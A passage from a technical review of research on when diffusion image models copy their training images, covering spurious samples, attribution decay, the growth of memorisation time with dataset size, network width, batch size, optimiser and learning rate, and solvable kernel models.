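The landscape's downhill direction is that of the empirical score. For two training examples at −1 and +1, the landscape has two valleys when the noise level σ is below 1, and they move towards the examples as σ falls. When σ is above 1, they merge into a single valley at 0, where there is no training example. Such a valley is a spurious state. In associative memories, spurious states appear when the system has to store more patterns than it can hold, and engineers regard them as faults.

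At zero noise, the formula's only valleys are the training examples, so it does not by itself predict spurious images in finished samples. A spurious valley can remain at zero noise only if a real network falls short of the minimiser. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a network that can learn the empirical distribution, and that they rely on experiments to extend it to ordinary networks.

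They trained models on sets of 38 different sizes from each of four image collections, and generated four times as many images as each training set contained. A generated image counts as memorised if it nearly matches a training image. It counts as spurious if it matches no training image but nearly matches another generated image, which means that different starting noises produced nearly the same image. If it matches neither, it counts as generalised.

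As n grew, the memorised share fell and the generalised share rose, while the spurious share peaked where the other two were equal. One model trained on pictures of clothing repeatedly produced a shirt with one sleeve, though the shirts in its training set had two sleeves or none. The usual tests for copies would classify this shirt as new each time.

Spurious images were also more stable than generalised ones. When the researchers added noise to finished images, the model could restore memorised images after the most noise, spurious ones after less, and generalised ones only after very little. In a simpler experiment with points on a circle, a model trained on two points reproduced them, one trained on nine had valleys at places with no training point, and one trained on 1,000 covered the circle.

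*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* showed in experiments on CIFAR-10 and church images that the peak in spurious samples moves to larger training sets as networks get wider. The peak's height is less meaningful than its position because it depends on how many images are generated. Generating eight times as many images as the training set holds, instead of four times, turned up more spurious samples.

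Spurious samples could also help explain why agreement dips between the two regimes that Zhang and colleagues found. If each network has its own valleys, two networks can disagree even when neither is copying. Nobody has yet tested this by looking for spurious samples in pairs of models trained on separate images. A sample classed as "generalised" in this scheme is not necessarily of good quality, since a garbled image that the model produces only once would also qualify.

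### Removing one image at a time

Training two models on separate sets of images changes every training image at once. In a study published in *Nature Communications* in August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT instead asked how much a generated image depends on any single training example. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) summarises their finding that this dependence shrinks as the training set grows. They call this effect attribution decay.

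The direct way to measure a training image's influence on a generated image is to retrain the model without that training image and generate again from the same noise. Repeating this for every training image takes far too much compute when the dataset is large. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Dai and Gifford, 2023) describes a method that needs less compute, using an ensemble of networks whose outputs are averaged at every denoising step. Each training image gets its own code of zeros and ones, with the same number of ones in every code, and network k trains only on the images whose code has a one in position k.

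Suppose there are four networks and image A has the code 1100, meaning that networks 1 and 2 have seen it. Switching those two off removes A's influence completely, with no retraining. Image B, with the code 1010, loses network 1 but keeps network 3. Every other image also keeps at least one network that has seen it, because each code has two ones and no two images share a code. Few networks are needed, since 20 networks with ten ones per code give 184,756 different codes.

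The drawback is that removing one image also shrinks the ensemble. In an early test on handwritten digits, Dai and Gifford gave all images of a digit the same code. Removing the digit shown in a sample changed what the sample depicted in 93% of cases, and removing a different digit changed it in 43%. They could not tell how much of the 43% came from the influence of the removed images and how much came from having only four of the seven networks left.

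For the 2026 study, researchers trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. For each generated image, they produced the versions that would have resulted if each part of the training data had been removed in turn, then measured how far the most different version was from the original. This distance, the "counterfactual radius", shrank as a power of the dataset size, whether they compared pixels or meaning. According to MIT, it also shrank when they retrained 1,282 separate models at small scale and when they held the removed fraction of the data constant, so the effect is not just a side effect of using ensembles or of each image being a smaller part of a larger dataset.

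The finding fits the experiments with separate training sets. If networks trained on entirely different faces compute almost the same function, removing one face from a training set should hardly change that function.

But an image can be a copy even when it does not depend on any single training example. If a picture appears twice in the training set, a model may reproduce it exactly, and deleting one copy does not change the result because the other remains. Similarly, Dai told Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that a model trained without David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* might still generate something like it from parodies and other traces of the work. Giving related images the same code partly solves this, because they can then be removed together. In one experiment the researchers removed each of 744 artists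 in turn, but this leaves traces of an artist's work in other people's pictures.

The ensembles may also copy less than ordinary models. If only half of the networks have seen a picture, the other half pull the average away from it. Exact removal of an example works only for such ensembles. A conventional network trained on all the images could still reproduce some of them. James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor quoted by MIT, expects attribution to fail for the models that matter most and concludes that courts will need other ways to assess copying.

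## Timing the start of copying as the dataset and the network grow

Gu's and Kadkhodaie's teams fixed the number of passes in advance, so their work left open how the start of copying depends on the size of the training set. Two groups studied this question in 2025, each unaware of the other's work until it had finished its own. The rule mentioned earlier, that memorisation time is proportional to n, comes from their measurements. The study by Bonnaire and colleagues won one of four best-paper awards at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Favero and colleagues published theirs in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

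### Small networks trained on grey faces

Bonnaire and colleagues cropped CelebA photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and converted them to greyscale to speed up training. Their training sets held between 128 and 32,768 faces, and their main network was a U-Net of width 32 with about 4 million parameters. They trained it using stochastic gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, the optimiser most developers use for diffusion models, because Adam adapts the step size for each parameter, which makes training times harder to compare. Each step used 512 images, or the whole training set if it had fewer. A typical run lasted 2 million steps and took about 50 hours on two high-end graphics processors. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 images, applied the one-third distance test and computed the FID against 10,000 test faces.

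At width 32, the FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. This is the quality time. The memorisation ratio was still zero at that point, and it stayed there for longer when the training set was larger. To compare the runs, the researchers divided each ratio by its final value and each step count by n. The rescaled curves fell on top of one another and began to rise at about 300 steps per training image:

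τ_mem ≈ 300 n

The proportionality also held with a threshold of a half or a quarter instead of one-third. It held when every step used the whole training set, so it does not come from larger sets showing each image less often. Dividing by the final value hides large differences in the share of copies each run ended with.

With 1,024 faces, the formula gives a memorisation time of about 307,000 steps, when the first copies should appear. The model produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47.2% of its samples were copies at 1.62 million steps, more than five times the memorisation time. Copying therefore increases gradually once it starts.

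### The losses separate before copies appear

Bonnaire and colleagues also tracked the training loss and the test loss at one low noise level. The two were almost identical at first, then separated after a number of steps that was again proportional to n. For every dataset size, this happened before the first copies appeared. The researchers explain the lag by saying that a network that has started to overfit needs more training before it is close enough to the empirical score for the generation process to end at a training image.

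A developer who stops training when the test loss starts to rise should therefore stop before the one-third test finds any copies. The model may still have memorised in a weaker sense, because the test would miss a model that is biased towards its training images but doesn't reproduce them. In *Early-stopping Too Late?*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues report traces of memorisation before overfitting in models trained on artificial data with a known score, and they note that early stopping has no explicit guarantee against memorisation. The training and test losses may also separate sooner at noise levels that Bonnaire's team did not track, since Kaiser and Kollmann found the largest gap at intermediate noise.

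### Wider networks learn and copy sooner

To see what network size does, Bonnaire and colleagues compared U-Nets of widths 16, 32 and 64. The final version of the study adds widths 8 and 48. Wider networks produced good images sooner and also began to copy sooner, and both times were inversely proportional to the width:

τ_gen ≈ 3,000,000 / W

τ_mem ≈ 9,600 n / W

The researchers give the first constant. The second comes from 300 steps per image at width 32 (300 × 32 = 9,600). The table shows the results of both formulas for two dataset sizes.

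| | Width 32 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality time, any n | 94,000 steps | 47,000 steps |
| Memorisation time, n = 1,024 | 307,000 steps | 154,000 steps |
| Memorisation time, n = 32,768 | 9.8 million steps (extrapolated) | 4.9 million steps (extrapolated) |
| n at which the two times are equal | about 310 | about 310 |

A network of width 32 trained on 1,024 faces generates good new images if training stops between about 94,000 and 307,000 steps. With fewer than about 310 faces, copying begins before the images are good, so there is no generalisation window. Doubling the width halves both ends of the window but does not change this minimum, because the width cancels when the formulas for the two ends are set equal.

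The figures for 32,768 faces are extrapolations, and the one long run at that size gives reason to doubt them. Bonnaire's team trained the width-32 network on 32,768 faces for 11 million steps, past the predicted start of copying. The training and test losses should have separated well before the run ended, but they were still close. One possible reason is that the network is too small, since it has 4 million parameters and the faces contain about 34 million pixel values. If so, the linear rule holds only for training sets that the network can memorise.

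The study does not derive the 1/W scaling for U-Nets. One plausible cause is that every width used the same learning rate, which sets how far each parameter moves per step. A wider network has more parameters moving at once, so its output changes more per step and it trains faster throughout. That would shorten the quality time and the memorisation time by the same factor. But in a test on artificial eight-dimensional data, where the memorisation time again grew as n/W, the researchers could not establish how the quality time depends on width.

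Given this scaling, some of the extra copying that Gu and colleagues measured in wide networks could come from those networks being further through their training, rather than from their greater capacity. Every network was trained for the same number of passes, so one 2.5 times as wide may have been 2.5 times as far along.

### Half a billion parameters on CIFAR-10

The U-Nets in the face experiments are tiny by current standards. Favero and colleagues trained much larger ones, with about 500 million parameters and a width of 256, on 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 colour images from CIFAR-10. Even the largest set contains only about 50 million pixel values, a tenth of the number of parameters. If only a shortage of capacity prevented memorisation, networks this large would not be expected to generalise.

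Favero's team trained all the models with Adam for 262,144 steps in batches of 128 images. They used dropout, which disables a random 30% of a layer's units at each step and usually reduces overfitting. At regular checkpoints they generated 32,768 images and applied the one-third test. They repeated the experiment three times.

For every dataset size, the training loss and the loss on held-out images fell together at first, then separated as the share of copies began to climb. By the end of training, that share was 100% for the smaller sets and 1% for the set of 16,384 images. The 1% would probably have risen with more training, because all the runs had the same number of steps and copying from the largest set started late. A model trained on the same 16,384 images but stopped when memorisation began produced no copies and had an FID of 5.4. Even with half a billion parameters, the network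 generalised before it started to copy, and dropout did not prevent the copying.

Favero and colleagues define the memorisation time as the first step at which the gap between the losses exceeds a fixed value. Bonnaire and colleagues determine it from the share of copies, which rises later. Under both definitions, the memorisation time grows in proportion to n. Favero and colleagues fitted a power law to their measurements and found an exponent close to one for each of several values of the gap.

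They also fitted the law to runs with at most 2,048 images and extrapolated to 16,384, predicting a time within 12% of the one they then measured. A developer could in principle find the onset on small subsets, with less compute, and extrapolate to choose a stopping time for the full dataset, provided the network and the training procedure stay the same.

The constant in the law differs between set-ups. The 500-million-parameter network, trained on 16,384 images, had begun to copy by step 262,144, or within 16 steps per training image, compared with about 300 for the width-32 network on faces. Its greater width explains only part of the difference, since the 1/W rule gives about 38 steps per image at width 256. The optimiser probably explains some of the rest. On artificial data, Bonnaire and colleagues found the same two phases with Adam as with plain gradient descent, but after far fewer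 steps.

### Image quality before and after the onset

The two studies got different results for image quality. On faces, the FID levelled off at the quality time and stayed flat while the share of copies rose. On CIFAR-10, the FID was best around the time memorisation began.

Differences in the data and the measurement could account for this. CIFAR-10 covers ten kinds of object, so a model that starts to repeat a limited set of training images loses more variety than a model of small grey faces would. Favero's team also compared their samples with all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, a reference set much larger than the training set, which makes a loss of variety easier to detect. Bonnaire's team used 10,000 test faces. Neither group ran the other's measurement on its own models, so these explanations are untested. The face model trained on 1,024 images had an FID of 35.1 after 190,000 steps, but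 comparing this with the CIFAR-10 values doesn't show which model is better, because the image populations and sample sizes differ.

This disagreement matters for early stopping. If quality levels off early, as on the faces, stopping well before the memorisation time leaves a safety margin without reducing quality. On CIFAR-10 the best images come right around the time memorisation begins, so any margin sacrifices some quality. A constant quality time is also hard to define when the FID has no plateau. In that case, a larger dataset helps because it postpones copying, which gives the model more time to improve.

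A model can also start copying before it has learned to generate good images. Favero and colleagues describe the faces that their two CelebA models produced before copying as coherent in their details but not as a whole. An open generalisation window therefore guarantees that the network can produce new images, but they may still be poor.

### Three regimes of dataset size and model size

Bonnaire and colleagues summarise their results in a diagram with the number of training images n on one axis and the number of parameters p on the other. For a given network, the smallest datasets lead to memorisation by the time the images are good, so early stopping doesn't help. With more images, the generalisation window opens. The network can still memorise the whole training set and will start to do so if training continues, but early stopping prevents this, an effect they call dynamical regularisation.

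Above a still larger dataset size, n*(p), the network can no longer represent the empirical score. It learns a smoother function that depends little on the particular training images, so it would not copy them however long it trained. This is architectural regularisation, which corresponds to Yoon and colleagues' hypothesis. In this picture, the capacity explanation is correct for large datasets but cannot explain why networks big enough to memorise their data generalise. Favero's CIFAR-10 models all belong to the middle regime, because they were all producing copies by the end of training.

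The researchers measured the boundary between the first two regimes directly by searching, for each network size, for the smallest n at which the model produced no copies at its quality time. When they repeated the search at three and eight times the quality time, the boundary moved to larger n. The linear rule would put the three boundaries at about 310, 940 and 2,500 images. By that rule, a model trained on 2,000 faces would produce no copies at three times its quality time but would produce some at eight times.

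The boundary of the third regime is much less certain. It should be the limit of these curves as training time goes to infinity, but the first version of the study presents this only as an expectation. The final version estimates the boundary from models trained for 2 million steps, on the grounds that the curves had stopped moving by then. That is hard to reconcile with the linear rule, which implies that at width 32, copying begins within 2 million steps only for datasets of up to about 6,700 images. A model trained on more images may produce no copies because it has not trained for long enough. The supplement to the first version also mentions that the team trained some models on large datasets for longer because they memorised only later. The estimate is therefore safer as a lower bound on n*(p). The 11-million-step run on 32,768 faces is better evidence that a capacity limit exists,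 but it covers only one network and one dataset size.

### Does a larger network need more data to avoid copying?

Bonnaire and colleagues report that the smallest workable dataset is approximately independent of p over the sizes they tried, and in the final version they restrict the claim to widths above 8. They list the limited range of p as a weakness of the study. If the smallest workable dataset does not depend on p at any size, a developer could make a network as large as they liked without needing more images, provided they stopped training sooner.

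The claim applies to networks with between 1 and 16 million parameters. Across this range p varies sixteenfold, but the width W, which is the quantity in the formulas, varies only fourfold. If the memorisation time fell as 1/W^1.25 and the quality time as 1/W, the smallest workable n would grow as W^0.25. It would rise by a factor of 2.4 between widths 16 and 512, but only by a factor of 1.4 between widths 16 and 64, which would be easy to miss in a comparison with few dataset sizes per width. The original experiments comprised 18 trained models for all combinations of n and W, too few to rule out such a dependence.

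A later experiment with a wider range of networks suggests such a dependence. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, the generalisation window shrank as the width grew from 256 to 4,096. The wider networks began to memorise much earlier, which is consistent with the 1/W rule, but they took slightly longer to produce valid samples, which is the opposite of what the rule predicts. If the two times get closer as networks grow, the dataset size at which they coincide must rise. The experiment used artificial data and different networks from the U-Nets trained on faces, so it does not refute the result for small U-Nets. Favero and colleagues trained only one size of network on CIFAR-10, so their image experiment cannot show whether that result holds for large U-Nets.

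## Training steps or passes over the data: a sweep over four settings

Bonnaire's and Favero's main experiments kept batch size and learning rate fixed, so they do not show whether copying depends on the number of training steps or on how often the network processed each image. In May 2026, Marion and Wu published a study that varies four settings in the same set-up. They trained class-conditional U-Nets on CIFAR-10 with Adam. The defaults were 2,048 images, about 93 million parameters, batches of 16 images and a learning rate of 0.0001.

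| Setting raised | Range | Start of memorisation | Best quality before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,048 to 16,384 | later | better |
| Parameters | 3 million to 201 million | earlier | better |
| Batch size | 16 to 128 | earlier | worse |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.0004 | later than proportional speed-up would give | better |

Marion and Wu treat memorisation as starting at the step where the test loss separates from the training loss. They measure quality by the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the Inception features of generated and real images onto many lines and averages the distance between the two sets along each line. Lower values are better. They use the lowest value before memorisation starts, because a model that copies its training images can also reach a low distance.

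It was hard to find a set-up that showed both good generation and copying. A network trained on very few images soon copies them but never generates well, while standard training on a large dataset gives good images but no copies within a feasible run.

### More data and more parameters

Increasing the dataset size, n, delayed memorisation in proportion to n. Copying also spread more slowly once it had begun, which helps to explain why Gu and colleagues found far fewer copies with 5,000 images than with 1,000 after the same number of passes. Larger datasets also improved the images generated before memorisation began.

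Larger networks started to memorise sooner, but their best images were also better. Shrinking the dataset also made memorisation start sooner, but it made the images worse. The ratio of parameters to training images, p/n, therefore can't describe both the onset of memorisation and image quality, since doubling the network and halving the dataset change it by the same amount.

### Image quality that worsens and then recovers

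The distance to the real images fell, rose and fell again, whereas Marion and Wu had expected it to fall while the network generalised and rise once it memorised. They call this double descent, a term more often used when test error follows this pattern as a model grows. During the rise, the network had a low training loss but generated a distribution far from the real one.

The distances to the training and test images rose and fell together, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the double descent. One hypothesis was that the network learns to remove heavy noise before light noise, and that quality drops in between. Marion and Wu tested this by splitting the losses by noise level and found no meaningful pattern. Similar experiments on ImageNet showed no double descent.

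They do see a temporary loss of quality in Bonnaire and colleagues' FID curves for greyscale faces, most clearly with 1,024 training images, although Bonnaire and colleagues described the FID as flat after its minimum. If the effect is common, a rising FID is an unreliable signal to stop training, because the rise may come from this temporary loss and not from memorisation.

### When steps and passes give the same answer

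The number of passes follows from the number of steps, the batch size B and the dataset size:

passes = steps × B / n

At 300 steps per image and batches of 512, memorisation starts after 300n × 512 / n = 153,600 passes, whatever the value of n. A memorisation time proportional to n is thus also a constant number of passes, as long as the batch size stays the same. Two different rules fit such data equally well:

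steps rule: τ_mem = a × n

passes rule: τ_mem = c × n / B

Here a is the number of training steps per image and c is the number of passes over the data. The two rules predict different memorisation times only when the batch size changes. Doubling the batch size leaves the memorisation time unchanged under the steps rule and halves it under the passes rule.

### Tests with every image in every step

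If each batch contains the whole training set, a step is a pass. The passes rule then predicts the same memorisation time for every dataset, while the steps rule still predicts a time that grows with n. Bonnaire and colleagues trained with full batches on 128 to 512 faces and found that memorisation time grew in proportion to n, so the largest set needed four times as many passes as the smallest. They conclude that a larger dataset delays memorisation because it changes the loss itself, so that overfitting takes more updates, and not because each image is repeated less often.

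For sets this small, their standard batch of up to 512 images contained every face, so the test never compared two batch sizes on the same faces. They extended the result to larger sets using artificial data drawn from two Gaussian clusters in eight dimensions. When each training step used the whole dataset, memorisation time grew linearly with dataset size up to 4,096 examples, both with gradient descent and with Adam.

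Favero and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 8,192 units on 128 random points in 64 dimensions, at a single noise level, and varied the batch size from 8 points to all 128. The losses separated after the same number of steps at every batch size, even though training with the largest batch had by then made 16 times as many passes over the data as training with the smallest. They got the same result with two ways of initialising the network. They call it a misconception that memorisation depends on how often training revisits each example.

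### A sweep that points to passes

Marion and Wu got the opposite result. At a fixed learning rate, memorisation started earlier in inverse proportion to the batch size, so batches of 128 needed about an eighth as many steps as batches of 16. To compare their runs, they plotted them against a normalised step:

T = τ × (2,048/n) × (B/16) × (η/0.00001)

where τ is the number of steps and η the learning rate. Since τB/n is the number of passes, T is 128 times the number of passes, multiplied by the relative learning rate. Before memorisation, the curves for different dataset sizes lined up on this scale, and so did those for different batch sizes. Once copying had begun, it spread at about the same rate on this scale for every batch size.

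Gu and colleagues also varied the batch size, from 128 to 896, but kept the number of passes over the data at 40,000 and raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. With 2,000 training images, the share of copies was 56.7% at the smallest batch size and 62.0% at the largest. The run with the largest batches took about 89,000 steps instead of 625,000, and its learning rate was seven times as high.

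Progress may depend on steps multiplied by learning rate, or it may depend on passes over the data, with the learning rate mattering little. All these runs went equally far by either measure, which would explain the small change. The result is harder to reconcile with the normalised step, by which the run with the largest batches is seven times further along, unless copying had already levelled off.

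| Study | Network | Optimiser | Batch sizes | Memorisation time follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnaire and colleagues | small U-Net, faces | gradient descent with momentum | whole set, 128 to 512 | steps |
| Favero and colleagues | one hidden layer, random points | gradient descent | 8 to 128 | steps |
| Marion and Wu | large U-Net, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 16 to 128 | passes |
| Gu and colleagues | U-Net, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 128 to 896, learning rate scaled | either |

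### What could explain the conflict

The optimiser may explain part of it. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters in proportion to the gradient, and the gradient of a random batch has the same average at any batch size. A larger batch only makes the gradient less noisy, so average progress per step should hardly change. Adam, by contrast, divides each parameter's update by the recent typical size of its gradient. Noise from small batches inflates that size, which shortens the part of the step that follows the average gradient.

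If noise dominates, the typical size of the gradient falls as 1/√B, where B is the batch size. A batch eight times as large should then speed up training by √8, or about 2.8. Marion and Wu found a speed-up of about eight, so by this estimate Adam accounts for only part of the effect.

The range of batch sizes may matter too. The gain from larger batches ends once a batch gives nearly the same gradient as the whole training set. Batches of 16 to 128 out of 2,048 images may be below that point, while Bonnaire's full batches are beyond it by definition. The passes rule could then hold for small batches and the steps rule for large ones. Favero's small batches did not follow the passes rule, but they came from a much simpler problem and a different optimiser.

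A decisive experiment would train one U-Net on the same images with batch sizes up to the whole set, using both gradient descent and Adam. It would test each combination of batch size and optimiser at a fixed learning rate and at a rate scaled to the batch size, then repeat the runs with a second dataset size. With 2,048 images and a fixed rate, going from batches of 16 to the whole set would leave the number of steps before memorisation unchanged under the steps rule and cut it by a factor of 128 under the passes rule. None of the four groups ran this combination of tests on images.

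The difference matters to developers who use a small run to decide when to stop a large one. If the large run also uses a larger batch size, copying may begin many steps sooner than the steps rule implies.

### Optimisers can change how the time grows with the dataset

Favero and colleagues compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent, each at the highest learning rate at which training remained stable. On sequences from an artificial grammar, copying began after nearly the same number of steps with both. In the network with one hidden layer, Adam changed the time before copying began by a constant factor, but that time was still proportional to n.

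The same number of training steps can produce different amounts of learning, depending on the optimiser. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (Schaipp, 2025) found a clear performance gap between Adam and stochastic gradient descent for a diffusion model of flow trajectories, and found Muon, a newer optimiser, highly efficient.

*Controlling Polar Exposure to Delay Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) challenges the linear rule more seriously. It fits memorisation time to a power of the dataset size n in a simplified model. At one noise level, the exponent was 1.15 for gradient descent with infinitely small steps, 0.80 for Adam and 0.30 for Muon, so doubling the dataset multiplies the memorisation time by about 2.2, 1.7 and 1.2 respectively. Muon makes its updates roughly equally large in every direction, which probably speeds up the slow learning that memorisation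 requires.

The exponent of 0.80 for Adam conflicts with the linear growth that Bonnaire's and Favero's teams both found with the same optimiser. Over an eightfold range of dataset sizes, it gives growth by a factor of 5.3 instead of 8, a difference their experiments should have been able to show. The exponent may depend on the data and the network as well as the optimiser. Nobody has yet published a comparable measurement for Muon on large image models.

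### Why a large learning rate can rule out exact memorisation

Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a Big Step*, argue that training with a large learning rate cannot settle at the empirical score, however long it lasts. Near a minimum, the loss is shaped like a bowl. If λ is its curvature in the steepest direction and z the distance from the bottom in that direction, one step of gradient descent gives

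new z = (1 − ηλ) × z

The distance shrinks only if ηλ is below 2. With a curvature λ of 10, a learning rate η of 0.15 halves the distance at each step, while a rate of 0.3 doubles it. Training with a large learning rate can therefore settle only in flat minima, where λ is less than 2/η.

The empirical score leads to a sharp minimum because it bends abruptly at low noise. For training examples at −1 and +1 and a noise level of 0.1, its slope is about −100 near each example and +9,900 halfway between them. At a noise level of 0.05, the slopes are about −400 and +160,000. Wu and colleagues prove, for one-dimensional data and a two-layer network, that a function with such bends requires high curvature in the loss. At a sufficiently low noise level, no stable minimum can come arbitrarily close to the empirical score if

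η > 4,096 σ² / (μn²Δ)

Here Δ is the smallest gap between two training examples and μ is the factor by which noising shrinks the data. Halving the noise level lowers this limit on the learning rate to a quarter of its previous value.

The guaranteed distance from the empirical score is extremely small, though. It shrinks as σ²⁰ with the bound on the network's weights that Wu and colleagues suggest as a safe choice. The theorem rules out exact memorisation but gives no useful estimate of how many samples would be copies. The limit also doesn't explain the effect of dataset size. For examples drawn uniformly from an interval, Δ shrinks as 1/n², so n cancels out of the formula. Wu and colleagues list the role of n among their open questions.

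Wu and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on ten points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, using fewer passes at higher learning rates to make the runs comparable. At a rate of 0.05, the generated samples lay close to the training points, while at a rate of 2 they spread out like the Gaussian. But a large learning rate favours nearly linear functions, and the score of a Gaussian is exactly linear, so this target suits the method unusually well. They acknowledge that a higher rate may not improve the quality of generated data in general.

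*A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026) offers another explanation, that large steps discourage memorisation by adding noise to training. The theorem doesn't require noise, since its proof also covers gradient descent with exact gradients. The 2026 sweep also casts doubt on the noise explanation, because smaller and noisier batches did not slow the spread of copying per pass.

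The sweep agrees with the theory in one respect. Higher learning rates gave better images and delayed memorisation on the normalised scale. Copying still began after fewer steps, but a fourfold increase in the rate reduced the number of steps by less than a factor of four. The highest rate tested was already close to the point where training fails.

However, the theory concerns where training can end, while the sweep found the benefits earlier, before memorisation began. Once it had begun, the learning rate made little difference. Marion and Wu, who wrote the 2025 study with two others, conclude that the field needs a theory of the whole course of training. The sweep also used Adam, to which the stability condition for gradient descent doesn't directly apply.

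### Is the absence of copying explained?

Marion and Wu consider it "largely resolved" why large diffusion models do not memorise. In their view, memorisation time grows linearly with dataset size, so for large datasets it exceeds any reasonable training budget. They want researchers to study instead what models learn before they memorise.

The best argument for this view is that a model trained for a few dozen passes over its data stops long before the point at which Favero's or Bonnaire's network began to copy. Favero's network, with half a billion parameters, began to copy within 16 steps per image at a batch size of 128, or about 2,000 passes. Bonnaire's much smaller network took about 150,000 passes. The linear rule also held in two independent studies and again in the sweep, with different networks, optimisers and kinds of image.

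But the sweep covers at most 16,384 images, and Marion and Wu call the extension to most practical models a conjecture. Larger networks memorise sooner, which reduces the margin. The choice of optimiser could reduce it much more. Going from a thousand images to a million multiplies the memorisation time by 1,000 under the linear rule, but by only about 8 if Muon's exponent of 0.30 also applies to large image models.

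Training time may also be the wrong explanation in some cases. The longest run of Bonnaire's network suggests that it was too small to memorise 32,768 faces. If so, the network's size prevented copying there, rather than early stopping.

Even where the linear rule holds, models memorise some images earlier than others. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* records the first training step at which each training example appears among the generated samples. Examples made of common elements appeared earlier on average, although every example occurred only once in the training set. The models also reproduced fragments of training examples before producing any complete copy. Stopping training before the usual memorisation time therefore protects typical images less than unusual ones, and it may not prevent partial copying.

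## Why the time to memorise grows with the dataset: models that can be solved exactly

In experiments, memorisation time grows in proportion to the dataset size, n. Nobody can yet solve the training of a U-Net mathematically, so to explain this growth, theorists study simpler models in which training separates into independent components, each with its own speed. In these models, the components that distinguish one training example from another are slow to learn, and become slower as n grows.

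### How an eigenvalue sets a learning time

Consider a model whose output is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input. Training changes only the weights, so the loss is bowl-shaped everywhere and not just near a minimum, and gradient descent moves along each of the bowl's axes independently. With small steps, the error along an axis of curvature λ shrinks as

error(τ) = error(0) × exp(−λτ)

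where τ is the number of steps times the learning rate. By time 1/λ the model has removed 63% of the error, and by time 5/λ more than 99%. The curvatures are the eigenvalues of a matrix that depends on the fixed functions and the training inputs. A small eigenvalue means a nearly flat direction, which takes a long time to learn.

Suppose that the empirical score has two components. The first is the structure that all the images share, with λ = 1. The second is the detail around each training point, with λ = c/n. With c = 1, the model has learned the following shares of each component:

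| Training time τ | Shared structure | Detail, n = 100 | Detail, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 39% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% |

The model takes the same time to learn the shared structure from either dataset. With 100 examples, it has learned about 5% of the detail by time 5, when it has barely finished learning the structure. With 1,000 examples, it doesn't reach 5% until time 50, so from about time 5 to time 50 it knows the structure but little of the detail.

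Large neural networks also typically learn smooth, slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, a tendency called spectral bias. At low noise, the empirical score consists of a smooth part close to the population score and sharp bends that depend on the individual examples. Bonnaire and colleagues think spectral bias probably causes the delay before memorisation. Spectral bias alone explains why the network learns the bends later, but a delay proportional to n also requires the eigenvalues associated with the bends to shrink as 1/n.

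### Each training point carries 1/n of the probability

Favero and colleagues derive the factor 1/n for kernel regression. A kernel K(x, y) specifies how much a correction to the output at y also changes the output at x. Very wide networks behave like kernel methods if their weights hardly move during training, which theorists call the lazy regime. The kernel of such a network is its neural tangent kernel, or NTK. Corrections come only from places where there are training inputs, so the error e changes as

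de(x)/dτ = −∫ K(x, y) e(y) p_σ(y) dy

where p_σ is the distribution of the noisy training examples. At low noise, it consists of n separate Gaussian clouds, one around each example, and each cloud holds 1/n of the probability.

Inside the cloud around a training point yᵢ, the empirical score is (yᵢ − x)/σ², a pull towards the centre. The population score hardly varies over so short a distance, so a network has to learn this local pull to memorise. To find out how fast it can do so, Favero and colleagues constructed test functions of the same shape, called scorelets. A scorelet increases linearly through one training point, changing from negative to positive there, and is zero outside the cloud.

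The average eigenvalue of a scorelet is the product of two small factors. Only one cloud contributes to it, which gives 1/n. The second factor arises because the positive and negative halves cancel unless the kernel distinguishes between points within the cloud. Close to zero distance, the kernel falls off as

K = K₀ − C r^ν

where r is the distance between two points. Distances within a cloud are of order σ, so the part that does not cancel is of order σ^ν. Together these give

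average eigenvalue ≈ constant × σ^ν / n

and therefore a learning time of at least order n/σ^ν. The exponent ν is 1 for the NTK of a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) and 2 for smoother kernels. Halving the noise level doubles the time in the first case and quadruples it in the second. The population score, by contrast, extends over all the clouds at once, and its eigenvalues settle at values that do not depend on n.

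The proof gives only a lower bound. A scorelet is a mixture of components with different eigenvalues, and the slowest takes at least as long as the average suggests, possibly much longer. Some components could be faster, but because no eigenvalue is negative, those with ten times the average eigenvalue can make up at most a tenth of the scorelet's squared size. The proof also assumes a single noise level, noise much smaller than the gaps between training points, and a kernel that depends only on distance. The last assumption doesn't hold for a U-Net, whose convolutions treat neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones.

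Numerical tests suggest that the bound is close to the actual time, at least in small networks. In the one-hidden-layer ReLU network that Favero and colleagues also used in their batch-size experiments, the training and test losses separated at a time proportional to n and to 1/σ, as the theory predicts for ν = 1. The same scaling appeared in a case the theorem doesn't cover, where they initialised the network so that its hidden units could change substantially during training.

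### A network with a frozen first layer

Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a specific network instead of a general kernel, which gives them both times and not just a bound. Their random-feature model has two layers:

s(x) = A g(Fx/√d) / √p

F is a fixed random matrix, g is an odd nonlinear function such as tanh, and training changes only A, starting from zero. Each of the p hidden units has d trainable weights, where d is the data dimension, so the network has pd trainable parameters. The data are Gaussian, which makes the population score linear. The analysis considers one noise level, infinitely small training steps, and the limit in which n, p and d all grow in fixed proportion.

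The training loss is quadratic in A, so training again separates into independent components. The relevant matrix has p rows and columns and contains the average products of the hidden units' outputs over the noisy training data. A component with eigenvalue λ takes a time of about

τ ≈ p / (dΔλ)

where Δ is the variance of the noise. When p is larger than n, and both are much larger than d, the eigenvalues fall into groups:

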